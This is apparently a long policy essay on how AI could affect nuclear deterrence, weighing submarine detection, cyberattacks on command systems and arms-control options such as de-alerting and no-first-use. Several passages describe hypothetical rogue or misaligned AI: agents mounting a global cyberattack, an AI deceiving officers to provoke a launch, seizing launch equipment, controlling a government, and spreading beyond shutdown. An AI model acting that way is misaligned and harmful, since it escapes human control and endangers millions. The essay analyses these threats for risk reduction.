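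Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses an arms race, but AI that did most of the engineering might reduce the price of an interceptor to $100,000. Pimpale's own evidence makes a reduction that large doubtful. At two rocket companies, research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending. Eliminating all of that spending would reduce costs by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting most of the remaining costs, such as materials, welding and launch operations.

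An attacker that disabled communications might not need to find every weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, but also the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 components, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its plan on the real network without risking discovery and perhaps war. AI therefore looks more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay would give the attacker more time to hunt for missiles.

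### How many launchers are enough?

A simple model shows how having more launchers protects a force. If an attacker destroys each of a state's *N* launchers with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.99ᴺ. The table also shows the effect of a slightly less effective attacker, and of a 20 percent chance of a failure that disables every launcher, such as a complete loss of communications.

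| Launchers | No retaliation if each is destroyed with probability 0.95 | No retaliation at 0.99 | No retaliation at 0.99 with a 20% risk of common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 13% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 49% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 68% |

Cutting from 200 launchers to 50 raises the more effective attacker's chance of destroying them all from 13 to 61 percent. The slightly weaker attacker, with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, would still have only an 8 percent chance of destroying all 50. The danger from cuts therefore depends heavily on whether AI can make an attack almost perfect. Even a 95 percent chance per launcher would be extraordinary against submarines.

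Adding launchers does not protect against a failure that disables all of them at once. In the last column, the chance of no retaliation is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99ᴺ, which never falls below 20 percent. If the launch order never arrives, none of the missiles can be fired, however many there are. Separate communication systems and different kinds of launcher would help more. Common errors can also ruin an attack, because if the attacker's software misidentifies a decoy in one place, it may make the same mistake everywhere.

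A leader would probably not treat even a 61 percent chance of success as good odds, since it leaves a 39 percent chance that at least one launcher survives. But strategists disagree about how much partial success is worth. Winter-Levy says most academics think an attack that destroyed 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons would still be disastrous for the United States. American policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Someone who holds the policy view has more reason to worry about cuts, because an attack that destroys 90 percent of 1,000 warheads leaves 100, while one that destroys 90 percent of 100 leaves only ten.

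The model leaves out the attacker's arsenal, which a negotiated cut would also shrink. At three warheads per truck, an attacker needs 600 warheads to target 200 trucks. With only 300 warheads, at least 100 trucks would escape even if the attacker knew where every truck was. But if the defender had also cut its force to 50 trucks, 150 warheads would be enough. The best cuts for stability would remove warheads from both sides while leaving each with plenty of launchers, for example by putting one warhead on each missile instead of several.

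### Which cuts weaken retaliation?

Of the possible cuts, retiring submarines would probably make nuclear forces easiest to destroy. Suppose an attacker had an 80 percent chance of destroying each submarine at sea, far above any realistic estimate today. The chance of destroying all of them would be 11 percent with ten submarines and 33 percent with five. A government could remove the same number of warheads by keeping all ten submarines and loading fewer on each. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even a lightly loaded one could destroy many cities.

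Retiring mobile missiles would also make an attacker's search easier, although decoys could partly make up for the loss. Removing the missiles' warheads and storing them at a few central sites might be just as harmful, because the attacker could hit those sites instead.

Cutting silo-based missiles kept on alert would do less harm. Accurate warheads have threatened silos for decades, so scrapping these missiles would remove relatively few weapons that could survive an attack. It would also ease the pressure to launch on warning.

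Silos still have some value. An attacker has to aim at least one warhead at each silo and usually has to hit it almost directly. Pimpale notes that silo missiles have the fastest reaction times and the hardest communications to disrupt. They are therefore some insurance against a breakthrough in finding submarines. *Minimum Deterrence (2014)*, a study released by the US Defense Department, examines what would happen if a small force relied mainly on submarines and they proved vulnerable. Cutting American silo missiles looks much safer than cutting American submarines, but a country without quiet submarines would have more reason to keep its silos.

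### What would a frightened government do?

A government may react to AI long before AI can find its weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that real or imagined improvements in surveillance could lead states to expand their arsenals or use weapons before losing them. Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Participants in their workshops divided roughly into people who thought tracking launchers was too difficult for AI, people who feared that even the appearance of success would cause panic, and people who expected opponents to fool the software. The participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI gained a new ability, before anyone understood its limits.

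Rivals would also find it hard to judge the threat. They could see a country putting many sensors in the sea, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice better software for analysing data the country already collects. A cautious government would have to plan for a breakthrough that might not have happened.

The most obvious response for a government that feared a first strike would be to build more weapons. That would make a complete first strike less likely, but it would undo the cuts and increase the number of deaths if a war happened anyway. The rival might see the new weapons as preparation for an attack and build more of its own. If AI had made interceptors cheap, the government could also end up paying more for each new missile than its rival paid to stop it.

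Launch on warning is quicker and cheaper, but it makes false alarms more dangerous. Geist and Lohn thought Russia was already moving toward it. Russia had once planned to rely on mobile missiles, but fears about American surveillance seem to have contributed to its renewed investment in large silo missiles.

A government that feared losing its communications could let commanders decide to launch without a new order. The force could then retaliate even if the capital had been destroyed, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake, and each would have less information than the national leader. An AI trying to provoke a launch would also have more people it could try to deceive. Britain has a slower version of this system. If a submarine commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, the commander opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order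 to retaliate. The commander has no need to hurry, which makes this safer than delegating authority during a crisis, but it would still be dangerous if the commander wrongly believed that Britain had gone silent.

Automatic retaliation would not depend on anyone surviving an attack or obeying an order to launch. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system before it settled on Perimeter. The automatic version would have had nobody like Petrov to doubt a false alarm, and an intruder who deceived its sensors would not have had to persuade anyone to launch.

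Smaller precautions have drawbacks too. Trucks that drive faster to avoid satellites will crash more often, and units that use their radios less are harder to control.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race to build human-level AI would make these dangers worse. They worry about AI surveillance, AI advice that favours escalation, and fast autonomous weapons that could attack nuclear forces or their command systems. As governments moved towards hair-trigger alert, they would have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. A race would also leave less time for negotiation. Their case, which draws partly on Geist and Lohn, is mostly theoretical, so it explains how the danger could grow but doesn't show how large it is.

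Geist and Lohn also describe a hopeful alternative to the vicious circle, in which better intelligence reassures each side that the other is not preparing to attack, and both feel safe with fewer weapons. Both sides would need peaceful intentions and similar intelligence. An agreement to cut silo missiles while protecting submarines and communications would give a government less reason for any of these responses than an equal cut to every part of its force.

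### What if AI advances too fast for anyone to respond?

Most of the countermeasures above take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. They expect second-strike forces to survive, but accept that very rapid progress could open short "windows of vulnerability". Even then, the leading country would need to test its new systems and change its military plans. It could not rehearse a strike on every enemy weapon, so its president would have to rely on an AI system having found them all, with millions of lives at risk if it had not.

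Pimpale worries that a strike on nuclear forces could become politically easier. Very accurate missiles would let an attacker use much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes the attack works. If it failed, retaliation could still kill millions in the attacker's own country.

Geist and Lohn largely set superintelligence aside, arguing that AI far beyond human ability would either save or destroy humanity whatever happened to nuclear weapons. That choice was easier to justify in 2018 than it is now. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* does consider superintelligence and concludes that nuclear weapons would mainly buy time.

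Its author doubts that even a country with a huge technological lead could be certain of destroying every weapon in a first strike, and thinks missile defence on its own would be too slow and expensive. But the country might destroy most of the weapons and intercept the rest. It could also avoid provoking retaliation by making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, while using AI to persuade the other side's leaders to give way. The author thinks this persuasion might work on leaders who had no help, but less well on those with capable AI advisers.

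On this view, a state has to use the time to develop its own AI and find new ways to protect its forces. The author thinks the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to keep up. Russia would be more vulnerable despite its much larger arsenal, since it can barely compete in AI and could eventually collapse under economic and military pressure. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable, partly because they have so few warheads.

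These are one writer's rough judgments about a technology that does not exist yet. They give small nuclear powers a reason to avoid further cuts but are much weaker evidence for keeping thousands of warheads. The writer rates China's chances as better than Russia's, even though China has about a ninth as many warheads.

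## Do nuclear weapons restrain whoever leads in AI?

The strongest objection to cutting nuclear arsenals is that they may limit what anyone can do with a decisive strategic advantage from AI. A country with a huge lead in AI could probably defeat any rival that had no nuclear weapons, but invading a rival that could still destroy a dozen of the leader's cities would be a terrible idea, however far behind that rival was. Deep cuts might therefore leave the losers of the AI race at the winner's mercy.

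### If deterrence holds, and if it breaks

Many people in the AI industry expect wars to be decided by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldstein and Salib (2025) start from that expectation in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. A country that alone had AGI could put the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists to work on missiles, drones and cyberattacks. It would also have a reason to attack soon, before its rivals developed AGI. The outcome depends on whether those rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

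If other nuclear powers can still retaliate, the country that leads in AI risks its own destruction by invading them, so winning the race does not let it "rule the world". If AGI can disable their weapons, the leader soon becomes the only country with a usable nuclear arsenal and could annex territory or demand tribute. Goldstein and Salib think this would be dangerous whichever country led, because threatened countries would take desperate measures to keep their deterrents working. They conclude that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops AGI first.

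It is unclear whether nuclear weapons would restrain whoever leads in AI. They are simple, dispersed and not networked, which may make them hard for an AI to disable. The evidence on submarines supports this for now.

It is less clear that an unrestrained leader would attack. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not go to war with the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. But its arsenal was small, and a country with AGI might expect a much easier victory.

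One of the desperate measures would be a "dead hand" system that launches nuclear weapons automatically unless someone keeps sending a coded signal to cancel the launch. A broken transmitter could start a war. Goldstein and Salib also imagine a weaker state hiding a large stockpile in a remote place and threatening to detonate it there to cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not stop the detonation, but it probably wouldn't cause a nuclear winter, because a remote site has little to burn and would produce little soot.

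### Why a weaker country can hold out

The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that nuclear weapons would still restrain whoever leads in AI. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side willing to run the greater risk wins, and that may be the weaker side if it cares more about the outcome.

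In a simple model, each side should accept a risk of nuclear war up to *V*/*C*, where *V* is the value to that side of what is at stake and *C* is the harm a nuclear war would do to it. Suppose a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to each side. A country facing invasion might value its independence at 60, so it would accept a risk of up to 60 percent. The invader might value the conquest at 10, so it should back down once the risk passed 10 percent. Better tanks or a bigger economy would not change either figure.

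Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still hasn't been able to make it give up its own. This is good evidence that a small nuclear force can be enough to deter a much stronger country. It isn't conclusive, because Seoul is also within range of North Korea's conventional missiles, as Fearon acknowledges, and would suffer terribly even in a war without nuclear weapons.

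### Threats too small to justify nuclear use

The same calculation can favour the country that leads in AI. If the dispute is over a distant island that the leader values at 5 and its opponent at 2, the opponent should give way first. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Ukraine, where American nuclear weapons failed to prevent Russia's invasion because Ukraine mattered too little to Americans for a nuclear threat to be believable. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

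A country with AGI might therefore fight many more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposing sides without attacking each other directly. It would usually win them. These wars need not greatly raise the risk of all-out nuclear war, provided the country left other nuclear states alone. On this view, if the United States lost the AI race, it would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory.

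Fearon gives two reasons why even proxy wars might be harder to win. He guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. New weapons also require factories, training and thousands of small decisions, which take time even if an AI designs the weapons overnight.

Nuclear weapons do little against pressure that never becomes an invasion. In the interview published by Rodriguez, Winter-Levy says deterrence does not end coercion or intense competition between states. A country could use AI to dominate trade or turn a rival's citizens against one another, and no single step would be worth fighting a nuclear war over. Fearon expects propaganda of this kind to produce more division and distrust rather than obedience. If an AI could make most people believe whatever its owner wanted, he thinks nuclear weapons would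 hardly be among the main worries.

Nuclear deterrence also protects some people much better than others. A little under half of the world's population lives in the nine nuclear-armed states. Everyone else depends on an ally's promise to risk nuclear war for them, or on the leader's restraint. So nuclear weapons could keep one country from conquering the whole world but still leave it able to dominate a large part.

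### Does the check work on a misaligned AI or a coup?

To deter an attack, a government needs to know whom to punish and what that opponent fears losing, and it might know neither if the attacker is a misaligned AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Real officials in that position would have no enemy capital to threaten. They might also threaten a foreign government that they wrongly suspected of the attack.

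A misaligned AI would have something to lose as long as it needed data centres, electricity and people to run them. But a government that knew where those data centres were could cut their power or bomb them with conventional explosives. The AI would have good reason to doubt a nuclear threat to destroy the whole industrial world, because carrying it out would destroy what the government was trying to protect.

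People who seized power inside a nuclear state would be harder to deal with, because they would get the weapons too. Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, an official or the leader of an AI project commands AI workers, and perhaps robots and drones, loyal only to that person. The existing government could not sensibly use nuclear weapons against its own capital. Other countries would hesitate to invade to reverse a successful coup because they would fear nuclear retaliation, as they do with North Korea.

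Foreign arsenals would still make it dangerous for the new rulers to conquer other nuclear states. Nuclear weapons could therefore confine a dictatorship to one country but also make it harder to overthrow. The same would be true if a misaligned AI controlled a government. In the sum of expected harms, arsenals lower the part of *D* that comes from conquest and may raise the part that comes from permanent dictatorship at home.

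### Could fear of losing start a nuclear war?

The opposite argument is that a nuclear-armed state may use its weapons, or threaten to, rather than accept permanent subordination. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) considers a period in which AI automates research and technology advances very quickly. The essay starts from the rough thought that, if we knew nothing else, such a period might seem as likely to multiply the risk of nuclear war by ten as to divide it by ten. On average, the risk would then be about five times as high ((10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 ≈ 5).

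Cotton-Barratt then separates two ways peace could fail. In "fundamental instability", there is no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping. This could happen if second-strike forces stopped working, or if one country was about to outmatch the rest of the world and could not credibly promise not to take everything. Both sides might prefer a deal to a war, but the weaker one would be unable to enforce the deal later, so it might attack while it still could.

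In a "failure to navigate", leaders do not reach a peaceful arrangement even though one exists. They may misjudge their position and hold out for better terms, or refuse to give up any sovereignty. A leader might also gain personally from a war that ruins the country. AI could make this worse, because a dictator who no longer needed human supporters would have less reason to care that a nuclear war would be unpopular.

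Arsenals matter most for fundamental instability. Suppose a state falling behind in AI sees a probability *p* that it will be permanently subordinated. Let *L* be the harm it would suffer from subordination and *W* the harm it would suffer from a nuclear war. Even if attacking its rival were certain to stop the rival's AI, attacking would make sense only if *pL* were greater than *W*. With invented values of 80 for *L* and 100 for *W*, it would not make sense even if subordination were certain. But if leaders convinced themselves that they could limit the harm from a nuclear war to 50, they would attack once *p* passed 62.5 percent.

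A secure deterrent helps in two ways. It lowers *p* for the country that owns it, because others can't conquer it, and it raises *W* for any country thinking of attacking it. A deterrent that its owner expects to lose within a year is much more dangerous, because the owner can still start a nuclear war and has a reason to do so soon.

Leaders do not always calculate like this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what AI can do. But he also thinks China might not want to stop American AI. It might be content to let the United States get there first, and then copy the results and put them to better use.

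In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study what makes a preventive war over AGI more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they conclude that the AI race raises the risk of war if people believe in powerful AI. This complicates Cotton-Barratt's recommendation of research and public explanation to help leaders understand the situation, because a government that learned how powerful AI might become could panic instead of negotiating earlier.

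Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably easier to reduce. One reply to *AI takeoff and nuclear war* on the forum LessWrong questions this, because governments already have plenty of analysts and advisers discussing whether to go to war. AI researchers might have more influence over how AI develops, and so over fundamental instability. Smaller arsenals would do little to stop leaders misreading each other, but keeping the remaining weapons safe from attack would remove one of the better reasons for starting a war.

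### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear to keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As Mazarr explains it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a country whose rival is close to superintelligence is in danger whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so it will sabotage the project, by secretly spoiling the training of a model or by physically damaging the equipment. If every country expects this, none will try to gain a monopoly.

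The name MAIM imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. But MAIM relies on attacking first rather than on the ability to retaliate, which Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks makes it far less stable. Each government would have to watch the other's AI closely and decide from ambiguous intelligence when to strike. AI is also likely to improve in many small, uneven steps, which would leave no obvious point at which to do so.

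Nuclear weapons limit how far sabotage can go. Mueller expects American and Chinese nuclear forces to discourage any large attack on either country's AI industry, even though China's force is smaller. If an attack were small enough, a threat of nuclear retaliation would not be believable, though the threshold is uncertain. The victim also might not be able to trace a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. Small attacks are therefore the easiest to get away with, but they may do too little to stop a well-funded project.

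A government that wanted to do more damage would soon run out of conventional options. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so he doubts that the threat is credible. A country that tried anyway might start the nuclear war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Wildeford is also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

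Mazarr's optimism about gradual progress is the weaker part of his case. He thinks neither government currently sees a moment of decisive defeat approaching, but admits this could change if a single clear threshold appeared. Very fast progress would revive much of the fear behind MAIM, but would not make sabotage any safer.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, along with measures to make those projects and society as a whole harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over racing or trying to slow AI down. Both proposals draw on the Cold War lesson that a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

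### Using nuclear weapons against a rogue AI

Some people have suggested using nuclear weapons more directly, to stop a misaligned AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. A warhead exploded in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. The United States could in theory use such pulses to destroy the computers the AI ran on.

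Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines this as one of three last resorts that the United States might be able to attempt quickly and alone. He finds that it would work only if four assumptions all held:

- The pulse would have to disable enough equipment. This is highly uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce its strength about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded.
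- There would have to be enough suitable warheads and missiles. A single explosion produces a very strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would take roughly 50 to 100.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. The power grid might fail even if the computers survived, and an AI with backups or shielded robots could recover while people struggled without electricity or communications.
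- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. Without prior agreement, the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for an attack meant to affect the whole world. If the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those instead.

The other two last resorts are not reliable either. The internet has so many alternative routes that nobody could easily shut it all down, and doing so would cripple much of society without removing the AI. Specialised AI programs that hunted the rogue system, or competed with it for computing power, look somewhat more promising, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that prevention and advance planning with other countries matter more than any of these last resorts. His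 analysis is preliminary, but the risk of retaliation alone would rule out the nuclear option in almost any situation.

### How many weapons would this take?

Deterring an invasion does not seem to require many warheads. By SIPRI's count, North Korea has about 60 and Britain has 225, and China has deterred the United States for decades with far fewer weapons than the United States has. Britain is a weaker example because it has a powerful ally. In the auction calculation, the number of warheads affects the result only through *C*, the harm a nuclear war would do to the invader, and *C* would already be very large if a few hundred warheads reached the invader.

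The defender is in danger if very few of its warheads would get through. If AI-aided attacks and missile defences lowered *C* for the invader from 100 to 12, the invader could justify a risk of up to 83 percent for a conquest worth 10, and the defender, who would accept only 60 percent, would have to give way. A state therefore needs enough weapons to be confident that some dozens would get through. The number it needs depends on how well it can hide and protect them.

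The same nuclear force that deters an invasion can also deter a major attack on data centres, but destroying a rival's AI industry would take many more weapons. A state with 300 warheads that fired one at each of several hundred AI sites would have none left to deter retaliation, while a state with 3,000 could make the same attack and keep most of its force in reserve. If anything, this favours cuts, because they would remove the means to wage the most dangerous kind of preventive war.

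Using electromagnetic pulses against a rogue AI might also take a large arsenal. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. At the same rate, covering all of it would take about 1,500, close to the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. But this plan is so likely to fail and to provoke a nuclear war that it is a poor reason to keep those warheads.

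It also matters whose weapons are cut. If the United States led in AI, the main nuclear checks on it would be the Russian and Chinese arsenals, and cutting its own arsenal would not weaken them. If China led, the American arsenal would be the most important check. In that case, the strongest reason for the United States to keep more than a few hundred warheads would be that AI might improve China's missile defences faster than American factories could build new weapons. Warheads in storage could provide some insurance against this without being ready to launch.

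## Which policies would reduce the danger, and what does each do?

Governments could cut their arsenals, make the weapons slower to launch, or restrict how AI is used around them. Most of these ideas are decades older than the worry about AI, and each helps with only some of the dangers.

### Lower limits on deployed warheads

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. As under that treaty, crews would meet a lower limit by moving warheads from missiles into storage, and each side would count the warheads the other still had deployed. In 2013 President Obama said the United States could safely cut its deployed warheads by up to a third, but Russia did not take up the offer.

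A lower limit on deployed warheads would barely change the chance that AI causes a war, because the remaining weapons would be just as easy to launch, but it would reduce the damage. If Russia and the United States each went down to 1,000 deployed warheads and used half of them in a war, about 1,000 would explode instead of about 1,800. For cuts in this range, Xia's famine figures imply an average of 0.7 million lives saved for each warhead that doesn't explode, so the limit would save very roughly half a billion people. That assumes the soot estimates are right and neither side has time to bring warheads out of storage.

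How much a lower limit would weaken deterrence depends on what a government wants its weapons to do. Threatening cities takes a few hundred warheads at most, but a plan to destroy a rival's nuclear forces needs more warheads whenever the rival adds targets. Aiming two warheads at each of 300 new silos, for example, takes 600. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association (2026) relayed an NBC News report that a Pentagon review would put less emphasis on this kind of plan. If it does, the United States could accept a much lower limit without weakening its ability to retaliate, but the report alarmed some members of Congress. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, argues that every nuclear-armed state already has more than enough weapons for deterrence.

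### Fewer warheads on each missile

Taking warheads off missiles can also change which side gains from a first strike. Suppose both sides have silo missiles with *m* warheads each, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo. Each warhead the attacker uses then destroys *m*/2 of the defender's. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker destroys five for every one it uses, which gives it a large advantage. With one warhead per missile, it uses two for every one it destroys.

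Single-warhead missiles would therefore help most if AI-aided surveillance or a fast conventional war frightened a leader, who would have less to gain by firing first and less to lose by waiting. The United States finished reducing its silo missiles to one warhead each in 2014. A treaty it signed with Russia in 1993 would have required both countries to do this, but it never took effect.

The drawback is that a missile with one warhead is easier to intercept than a missile with ten. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI study (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), reports that Pakistan is developing multiple warheads for its medium-range missiles, partly because India is improving its missile defences with AI. If AI makes interceptors cheap, other states will probably want multiple warheads too.

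### Retiring silo-based missiles

Scrapping silo missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms more than any other cut, because these missiles are the main reason to launch on warning. The change is also hard to reverse or hide. After earlier treaties, both superpowers blew up hundreds of silos and left them open so that satellites could see them.

William Perry, a former US defence secretary, has argued for retiring America's silo-based missiles, but the Air Force is building a replacement. Supporters of the silos point out that an attacker would have to use about 800 warheads against 400 silos, or about 45 percent of Russia's deployed warheads. Without the silos, the attacker could concentrate on a few submarine and bomber bases.

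Some people also see AI as a reason to want more land-based missiles. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which warns that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines and recommends missiles on trucks as a backup. If the trucks could stay hidden, their owner would not need to launch on warning. So a government that replaced its silo missiles with mobile ones might reduce the danger from false alarms without cutting any warheads, though at great expense.

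### De-alerting

De-alerting puts time between an order and a launch. Some methods add seconds and others add weeks.

| Method | What changes | Rough time to restore readiness |
|---|---|---|
| De-targeting | Operators remove target coordinates from the missiles' computers | Seconds to minutes |
| Safety switches | Crews visit each silo and block ignition by hand | Hours for one silo, perhaps a day for a large force |
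| Removing parts | Crews take out an essential component and store it elsewhere | Days |
| Distant patrols | Submarines stay out of range of their targets | About a day for every 1,000 kilometres |
| Separate storage | Crews take warheads off missiles and keep them in depots | Days for the first weapons, weeks or months for a large force |

The real times would depend mostly on the number of crews. To take invented numbers, 40 teams that needed two hours at each silo could restore a force of 400 silos in 20 hours. If there were 20 teams and each could remount one warhead a day, the same job would take 20 days. In 2012 a commission of the campaign group Global Zero, chaired by the retired US general James Cartwright, proposed a force that would need 24 to 72 hours to become ready.

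Governments have taken nuclear weapons off alert before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush did so with American bombers and 450 older missiles, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon did the same with about 500 Soviet missiles, both without waiting for a treaty. Britain has said since 1998 that its patrolling submarine normally needs several days' notice to fire. Outside analysts still count some British warheads as on alert, presumably because nobody outside the submarine can check that claim.

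A short delay would deal with most false alarms. It took six minutes to dismiss the 1979 warning, and in 1983 Petrov was sure after about 23 minutes that the warning was false, so a one-hour delay would have outlasted both. A delay of days would be more useful against deception or persuasion, which can go on for weeks. It would also help a great deal against an AI that had gained control of launch equipment.

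The main objection to de-alerting is that, in a crisis, each government would rush crews to the silos to get its weapons ready before the other's. Whoever finished first could attack while the other's missiles were still disabled, and each would see the other's work as preparation for an attack. The Obama administration rejected de-alerting partly for this reason in its 2010 review of nuclear policy.

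The danger of this race would depend on how many of the other side's missiles the winner could destroy during its head start. Suppose each side has 400 silo missiles off alert, and one side gets 100 of them ready a day early. If each missile has one warhead and each target needs two, the early side can destroy only 50 of the other's 400. If each missile has ten warheads, it can target all 400 and have 200 warheads left. States would therefore be much safer if they reduced the number of warheads per missile before taking missiles off alert.

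Submarines at sea further reduce the advantage of restoring readiness first, because their crews can do it under water, where the other side can't see or attack them. Supporters of de-alerting add that governments already raise their readiness in a crisis by dispersing bombers and sending submarines out of port, so permanent alert does not prevent a race. These are good arguments for Russia and the United States as long as submarines stay hard to find. A country that relied on a few land-based missiles would have more reason to worry about restoring readiness after its opponent.

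AI could start such a race by mistake. A government that saw fake images of crews working at its rival's silos might begin to prepare its own missiles, and the rival would then see real preparations. But leaders could still call off this mistaken mobilisation, because neither side would have launched.

Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls for de-alerting and de-targeting, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). De-targeting alone would do very little, since operators can restore the target coordinates almost at once.

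### Ending launch on warning

A president could end launch on warning with an order. Planners would remove the option and crews would stop rehearsing it, while the missiles stayed as ready as before. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues call misleading because the missiles would launch before any enemy warhead exploded.

The change would protect against false warnings, whether they came from a faulty sensor, an AI model's mistake or a deliberate fake. It would protect much less against an intruder in the launch system, because the missiles could still be launched within minutes.

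If the United States waited instead of launching on warning of an attack, it could at worst lose all 400 of its silo missiles. With one warhead on each, that is 23 percent of its deployed warheads, and the submarines at sea would still be able to retaliate. Russia keeps more of its force on land, so it would be giving up more by waiting. Rivals could not verify the change, so it might not reassure them, but it would still make the country that adopted it safer from its own false alarms.

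Su and colleagues find that states are more committed to these plans than before. A retired colonel of China's missile force has said that China can retaliate before enemy weapons land. India, which promises not to use nuclear weapons first, has begun to keep some missiles in sealed canisters that allow the warheads to be fitted in advance. Some analysts think it is building the ability to launch on warning.

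Warning times between neighbours can be much shorter than between Russia and the United States. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. No leader can make that decision in 45 seconds, so a government that insisted on responding before impact would have to automate much of the response. If Pakistan decided to wait until after impact, it would remove this reason to hand the response to AI.

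### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

A no-first-use promise rules out nuclear use except in reply to a nuclear attack. A sole-purpose declaration is slightly looser, because the government says only that its nuclear weapons exist to deter nuclear attack. Neither changes any hardware, but a government that took its promise seriously would change its war plans and might scrap weapons useful mainly for a first strike.

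A promise to use nuclear weapons only against nuclear attack would give a nuclear power's leader one more reason to hold back if AI made a conventional war go badly, or if a cyberattack damaged the country's command network. The promise would not help much with a false alarm, because a leader who launched on a false warning would believe the other side had launched first. To protect against that, a state would also have to wait for a detonation before launching.

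A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has a bigger drawback in a world where one country has a huge lead in AI. A weaker state facing invasion by much better conventional forces could deter it only by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. If that state made the pledge and its rival believed it, the state would lose the protection that nuclear weapons now give North Korea. American allies that rely on the United States to deter a conventional invasion have a similar objection to an American pledge.

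China has a no-first-use policy, and in October 2026 India said it was ready to turn its own into a multilateral legal agreement. By contrast, Su and colleagues note that France, the United States, North Korea and Russia have all published policies since 2017 that allow nuclear use in response to some non-nuclear attacks. Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon, wants limited nuclear options that the United States could realistically use to manage escalation (Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026)).

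### Abolition

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from possessing, testing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately and then destroy them by a deadline.

If every nuclear-armed state gave up its weapons, no AI could launch or exploit the existing arsenals. But the world would lose the check that nuclear weapons place on whoever leads in AI, and states would still know how to build them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that war between disarmed powers could begin as a race to rearm, and AI that speeds up engineering would make such a race faster. Cheating would also matter more, because a state with ten hidden warheads could threaten ten cities without fear of retaliation if its rival had none, whereas the same ten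 would give it little advantage over a rival with 200.

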